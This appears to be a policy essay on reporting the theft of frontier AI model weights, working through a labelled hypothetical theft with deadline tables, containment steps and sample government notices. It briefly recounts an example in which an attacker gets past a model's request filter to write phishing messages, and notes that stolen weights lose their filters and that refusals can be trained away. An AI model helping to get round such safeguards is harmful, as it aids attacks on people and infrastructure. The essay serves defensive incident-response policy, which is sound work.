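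Opponents can fairly reply that the danger from a stolen model is much less certain. It may help a criminal little more than free models already do, and it matters less as better models appear, while plutonium remains dangerous for thousands of years. Opponents may also fear that a nuclear-style reporting rule will lead to nuclear-style licensing, which would restrict harmless research and the publication of open models.

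These objections are strong against a rule that treats all weights alike, but much weaker against requiring a phone call when one of the few models that could do serious damage is stolen or leaked. The NRC already sets deadlines according to danger, allowing one hour to report a lost shipment of the most dangerous material and four hours for other shipments. A reporting duty also doesn't need a licensing system. The defence clause works through contracts, and a government that buys AI models could put similar terms in its own contracts.

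The one-hour deadline is harder to apply to model weights. It makes sense for nuclear material because the NRC has an operations centre to take the call, and licensees know the number. For weights, even a 15-minute notice would usually come too late to stop the copying, so its benefit would depend on how officials responded. If nobody on duty knew what model weights were or whom to warn, a report within an hour would achieve little more than one within a day. A government should therefore set up an office to handle these reports before requiring them within an hour.

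## One theft worked through: contents and timing of each notice

The theft and the companies in this section are hypothetical. Ostrel is a private American developer that sells access to its closed frontier model, O-2, in the United States and the European Union. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Brindle, a publicly traded American cloud provider with customers in both places, stores a 500-gigabyte copy of O-2's weights.

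At 8 a.m. on Monday 8 February 2027, a Brindle engineer finds that someone used a colleague's stolen credential to read the whole set of weights on Sunday night. At 2 p.m., network logs confirm that the data went to a server outside Brindle. The copying took about seven minutes. Nobody is hurt.

### When each notice is due

Suppose Brindle phones Ostrel at 9 a.m., an hour after the discovery. The table gives the latest permitted time for each first notice, in a single time zone. The last two rows show the deadlines that would apply if the thief had taken nuclear material or a pathogen instead.

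| Rule | Sender and recipient | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour term, as in OpenAI's professional services measures | Brindle to Ostrel | Tuesday 9 February, 8 a.m. |
| 48-hour term, as in OpenAI's supplier measures | Brindle to Ostrel | Wednesday 10 February, 8 a.m. |
| NIS2 | Brindle to a national authority | Tuesday 9 February, 8 a.m., if the theft affects its service in the EU |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Ostrel to a privacy regulator | Thursday 11 February, 9 a.m., if someone could extract personal data from the weights |
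| EU Code of Practice | Ostrel to the AI Office | Saturday 13 February |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Brindle to its shareholders | Friday 19 February, if Brindle decides on 12 February that the theft is material |
| California, New York and Illinois | Ostrel to the state | No deadline, because nobody is hurt |
| CIRCIA | Ostrel or Brindle to CISA | No deadline, because the rule is probably not in force yet |
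| Nuclear material | Holder to the NRC | Monday 8 February, 9 a.m. |
| Pathogens | Laboratory to CDC or APHIS, and the police | Monday 8 February, immediately |

Brindle's 24 or 48 hours are better counted from 8 a.m., because both of those terms cover suspected incidents. Brindle might argue that the time began at 2 p.m., when the logs confirmed the copying. If Brindle used all the time it had, Ostrel's five days would start later, and the European report would be due on Sunday 14 or Monday 15 February.

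Ostrel may also have to revise its Model Report, in which it explains to the AI Office why O-2's risks are acceptable. The Code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a serious incident involving the model as an example of a reason to update the report. If Ostrel's explanation relied on the filters around O-2, it doesn't hold for a copy without them. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for the revision, so Ostrel would probably submit it well after the incident report.

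### What each recipient would know if everyone waited

Now suppose that Brindle has a 48-hour term and every sender waits until the last permitted moment.

| Time since discovery | Ostrel | European authorities | American authorities | Other holders of O-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 24 hours | Nothing | A national authority knows that Brindle suspects a malicious breach | Nothing | Nothing |
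| 72 hours | Which files left, and when | The national authority has a first assessment and traces of the intruder | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 days | Probably whether the thief can decrypt the files | The AI Office still knows nothing; its report is due on day 7 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 15 days | Probably how the thief got in | The AI Office has the Code's seven items | Whatever Brindle has told its shareholders | Whatever Brindle has told its shareholders |

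The American government could therefore learn from a stock market filing that someone had stolen an American company's best model. Brindle would make that filing only if it were a listed company and decided that the theft mattered to its shareholders.

If the companies passed on what they knew when they knew it, the same two weeks would look very different:

- **1 hour:** Ostrel knows that a stolen credential read every O-2 file at Brindle. It can confirm that the access wasn't legitimate and start calling the other companies that hold the weights.
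- **24 hours:** American and European officials know which model the thief copied and what it can do. The other holders have checked for the same intruder.
- **72 hours:** Everyone who received the first notice knows whether the thief can decrypt the files.
- **5 days:** The AI Office has had its initial report since Monday, and software makers are fixing flaws that O-2 could help the thief exploit.
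- **15 days:** Officials have the cause, a list of known copies and any corrections.

In both versions, Brindle finds the access at 8 a.m. on Monday and confirms the copying at 2 p.m. The versions differ in how soon the companies pass on what they know, so none of this requires a faster investigation.

### Brindle's containment duties, in order

Brindle can't get the copy back, but it can stop the thief from taking anything else. It should do the following:

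1. Block outbound traffic from the storage area, in case a transfer is still running.
2. Revoke the stolen credential and end every session opened with it. Changing a password doesn't always disconnect someone who is already logged in.
3. Phone Ostrel. A second engineer can do this while the first is still working on steps 1 and 2.
4. Save the access logs, network logs and images of the affected machines. Brindle should isolate these machines but leave them running, because switching them off erases whatever is in memory.
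5. Look for anything the intruder left behind, such as a new account, and list everything else the credential could open, especially encryption keys.
6. Check whether the intruder reached other customers, and warn those who are exposed.
7. Give Ostrel and the police the address of the server that received the files, so that they can ask its owner to preserve the evidence and take the copy offline.
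8. Restore normal access only when Brindle and Ostrel agree that the way in is closed.

Blocking traffic comes first because it can be undone in a minute if the alarm is false. Saving evidence comes before searching for the intruder because a search can overwrite traces. Brindle would need Ostrel's permission in advance to block traffic if their contract barred Brindle from interrupting service.

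### Building the first notice

Existing rules overlap on much of what a notice should contain. Anthropic's terms for contractors, the EU Code and the pathogen rule all require the sender to identify what was affected and when. Anthropic's terms, the Code and the GDPR also require the sender to explain what happened and what they are doing about it. Anthropic's terms and the GDPR require a contact as well, which makes a notice much more useful.

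Four more items appear in only one or two of the rules but take little effort to provide. The pathogen rule calls for an estimate of the quantity and a list of the authorities already told. The nuclear rules call for the status of the attack and, in the later written report, the time of discovery.

Weights need six further items:

- **Model and version.** Brindle may know only the name of a folder, so Ostrel has to supply this.
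- **Completeness.** A thief with a fifth of the files can't run the model.
- **Encryption and key.** A thief with encrypted files and no key can't run it either.
- **Safeguards.** The copy may refuse dangerous requests, or it may be an early version that was never trained to.
- **Dangerous capabilities found in testing.** These determine whom officials should warn. Software makers need to hear about a model that finds software flaws, and health authorities about one that helps design pathogens.
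- **Other places that hold the weights.** The thief may try the same method there.

At 9 a.m. Brindle can describe the access, estimate when it happened and say whether the files were encrypted, but it can't say what O-2 can do. It should phone Ostrel with what it knows and leave Ostrel to complete the notice for governments.

### The first notice, filled in

Ostrel sends this notice to the FBI, CISA and the AI Office eight hours after Brindle's discovery.

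| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | First notice of a theft, 4 p.m., Monday 8 February 2027 |
| Contact | Ostrel's duty security officer and a deputy, both available by phone day and night |
| What happened | An intruder used a stolen Brindle credential to copy model weights |
| Time of theft | Sunday 7 February, about 11:10 to 11:17 p.m. |
| Time of discovery | Brindle found the access at 8 a.m. on Monday and told Ostrel at 9 a.m.; logs confirmed the copying at 2 p.m. |
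| Model and version | O-2, version 2.1, on sale since October 2026 |
| Amount copied | About 500 gigabytes, the size of the full set; Ostrel does not yet know whether every file is complete |
| Encryption and key | Brindle stored the files encrypted; Ostrel does not yet know whether the intruder can decrypt them |
| Safeguards in the copy | Refusals from training, which a thief can remove; none of Ostrel's filters or monitoring |
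| Dangerous capabilities | In Ostrel's tests, O-2 found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used software; it gave little help with biological weapons |
| Known harm | None |
| Way in | Brindle revoked the credential at 8:05 a.m. and is looking for other ways in |
| Other holders | A second cloud provider and an outside evaluator; Ostrel warned both by 10 a.m. and will name them by phone |
| Evidence | Access logs and network logs, which Brindle has saved |
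| Requests to officials | Ask the owner of the receiving server to preserve it; tell makers of widely used software to expect attacks |
| Authorities told | FBI, CISA, AI Office |

The notice is worth sending even though two of its most important entries are incomplete. Officials learn from it that a model good at finding software flaws may have been stolen, and which facts to expect next.

The table covers all seven items that the Code requires in an initial report. If Ostrel also enters them in the Commission's form on Monday afternoon, it will meet the Saturday deadline.

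In the United States, the company could voluntarily send its report to CISA. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, describes how companies can share information about AI-related security incidents and software flaws, and what CISA may do with it. Its checklist of information to send would help a company reporting under pressure, but because the process is voluntary, it won't produce a report from a company that wants to keep the theft quiet.

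### The follow-up report

By Tuesday 23 February, 15 days after the discovery, Ostrel has answers to most of the open questions. It puts corrections to the earlier notice at the top of the new one, so officials don't have to compare the two line by line.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Follow-up report, Tuesday 23 February 2027; incident still open |
| Corrections | The intruder can read the files. Brindle's storage system decrypted them automatically for the stolen credential. Ostrel told officials this by phone on Wednesday 10 February |
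| Completeness | Every file left in full, along with a file that describes the model's architecture, so the thief can run O-2 |
| Cause | On 3 February, a Brindle engineer typed a password into a fake login page. The account could read the weights without a second person's approval |
| Reason for the delay | The transfer set off an alert on Sunday night, but nobody at Brindle was watching |
| Known copies | The owner of the receiving server took it offline on 9 February and gave police an image of its disk. Its logs show a further transfer to an address that police have not identified |
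| Known harm | None; Ostrel has found no copy on public file-sharing sites or forums |
| Other holders | Both checked their logs back to 1 January and found no sign of the intruder |
| Corrective measures | Ostrel replaced its encryption keys on 9 February. Since 15 February, Brindle has required two people to approve any bulk copying of weights |
| Still unknown | Who the thief is, and whether anyone has altered or sold the copy |
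| Next report | By 23 March, or immediately if a copy appears |

Ostrel reported the correction about encryption before this report because it was the most urgent item. It meant that the thieves had a working model rather than files they might be unable to use. If a rule required only a first notice and a final report, officials could go weeks without learning this.

Ostrel also keeps the incident open. Brindle has closed the way in, but at least one working copy is missing.

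### Who should see which parts

The full report would help Ostrel's competitors defend themselves, but it could also help another thief. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early solution, in which developers would tailor the safety information they share to each recipient. Governments would get sensitive details about how developers build and run their models, while other developers and independent experts would get information about risks, incidents and safeguards.

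Their list includes stolen weights. They call for "complete incident reports" to all three groups on outside breaches and on leaks by insiders or third parties. But they would share the list of a developer's cloud providers and data centres only with governments. By the same logic, Ostrel should tell officials who else holds O-2 and leave that row out of the version for competitors.

Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from some reports to protect its reputation, though they admit that readers may guess it. In this case they probably would, because few companies store a 500-gigabyte frontier model at Brindle. They also suggest protection from liability arising from a report, and penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting. These two measures fit together well, since Ostrel could write frankly but would still have to take care to be accurate.

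Their principle of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive it, suits test results and lessons learned better than warnings about a break-in under way. It gives companies a reason to join. But a small developer that had stayed out might also store its weights at Brindle, and it would need the warning as much as anyone. Withholding the warning would penalize that developer for not joining, but it would also help the thief.

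Ostrel could send its competitors a shorter warning through the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, if it had joined. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which should reassure a company that fears its rivals will use the news to win customers.

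The Frontier Model Forum says the agreement has led to concrete security improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in the exchange can itself create a duty to report to a regulator. That concern is reasonable for rumours and near misses, but a company that tells its competitors about a confirmed theft should have to tell the government too.

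### A 24-hour deadline for national security

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that American developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Ostrel heard from Brindle at 9 a.m. on Monday, so it would have until 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Anthropic's proposed federal rule would give it until 23 February.

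Under the proposal, the developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the model doesn't pose a national security risk in public use. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a beginner find software flaws, and support this with an experiment in which beginners did no better with the model than without it. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case.

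Ortega prefers this to a definition based on what "could plausibly" cause harm, because the staff on duty may not be able to judge that. If someone is using the model to plan an attack on a water plant, the staff may have no expert on water plants to call. With a case already written, they can compare the event with its claims.

After the notice, the agency would coordinate containment. It could later investigate the cause, with access to the model and the developer's records, and order all relevant developers to improve their security. Ortega models the deadline on those in other dangerous fields. American laboratories, for instance, must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours when a genetically modified organism escapes containment.

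His worked example is an attack on an electricity grid. A criminal uses a model through its API to write convincing, personalised phishing messages to the grid's employees. The developer had claimed that its safeguards would withstand attempts to bypass them, so the attack weakens its case. Six hours after the discovery, the developer phones the agency, describes the attack, passes on what it knows about the attacker and says it has blocked the attacker's access. The agency warns the grid and informs the police.

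Twenty days later, the agency begins investigating the cause. It finds that the attacker used a new trick to get past the filter that screens requests. It then requires other developers to test their filters against similar tricks and to cover phishing in their national security cases.

Ortega designed the proposal for misuse of publicly available models and doesn't discuss stolen weights. Whether it would cover the theft of O-2 depends on what Ostrel had claimed:

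- If Ostrel had claimed that its filters stop people from using O-2 to attack software, the theft weakens the claim, because the copy has no filters. Ostrel must report.
- If Ostrel had claimed that O-2 isn't capable of helping with such attacks, the theft alone changes nothing. The stolen copy is no more capable than the original, at least until the thief trains it further.

That distinction is sensible, since the loss of a harmless model matters less. But Ostrel would decide which claims to make. Ortega acknowledges that developers would have an incentive to make as few as possible, and suggests that the agency review each case before release to ensure that it includes broad claims. He does not say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim.

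An unreleased model is a bigger gap because it would have no national security case for a theft to weaken. Ortega notes that developers could write cases for models they use internally. For theft, a simpler fix would be to require a report of any confirmed copying of secret frontier weights, regardless of any national security case. The person on duty at 2 p.m. on Monday can tell that the files were taken but may not know whether O-2 threatens national security.

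### How fast is too fast

The Frontier Model Forum warns that setting deadlines as if developers had already found the root cause will lead to "premature and unreliable reports" or place unrealistic burdens on companies. It also warns that broad definitions will produce so many reports that officials will struggle to find the important ones. Both points are fair, even though the Forum's members have an interest in narrow rules because they are among the companies that would have to report.

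Ostrel's example supports leaving the cause out of the first notice. On Monday, Ostrel couldn't have explained how the thief got the password, and officials didn't need to know. They needed to know which model was stolen, what it could do and when it was taken, and Ostrel could tell them all three. Ostrel also said what it didn't know, so nobody had to guess.

An early notice can be wrong, so before acting on one, officials should consider how much harm a mistake would do. Telling software makers to patch quickly makes their software safer even if no theft happened. Seizing a server requires much more certainty, because it would do real damage if the server belonged to an innocent company.

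False alarms are a stronger reason to wait, but mostly for reports to governments. Suppose 50 developers each had 20 alarms a year in which an account unexpectedly read weight files, and nearly all were innocent. Each developer would get fewer than two calls a month from its partners, which is tolerable. If every alarm also went to the government, officials would receive 1,000 reports a year, almost three a day, and might well stop reading them carefully. These numbers are invented, but developers could measure the real ones before anyone set a threshold.

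It therefore makes sense to give the two notices different triggers. Brindle should call Ostrel on suspicion, because Ostrel can often tell within minutes whether the access was legitimate. Ostrel should notify the government once logs confirm the copying, or after 24 hours if it still can't rule copying out. In this case, waiting for confirmation would delay the government's notice by six hours but make the report much better. If the model could help kill large numbers of people, Ostrel should call the government as soon as it has a credible suspicion.

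Ostrel should also be able to withdraw a report, as nuclear licensees can. If it had found from its logs at 2 p.m. that the data went to one of its own backup servers, it could have withdrawn the report with a short call to everyone it had warned. Officials shouldn't penalise a company for an honest false alarm, because other companies would then wait until they were certain before reporting.

### If the report leaks

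The notice itself would be valuable to a criminal because it describes how an intruder got in, what the stolen model can do and, in its fullest form, where to find other copies. Kolt and colleagues warn that malicious actors could intercept such reports, and recommend that developers protect them as carefully as they protect information internally. They also want officials to show that they can keep the information secure before receiving it.

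Ostrel can limit the damage by being careful about what it puts in writing. It names the other holders by phone, and it doesn't describe the weakness at Brindle in detail until Brindle has fixed it. It also avoids its ordinary email system until it knows the intruder can't read messages there.

Ostrel should give O-2's file fingerprints to investigators and large hosting sites in confidence. These are short codes calculated from the contents of a file, and a hosting site can use them to recognise an exact copy of O-2 without needing the weights for comparison. If Ostrel published the fingerprints, a buyer could use them to check that the thief was selling the real model.
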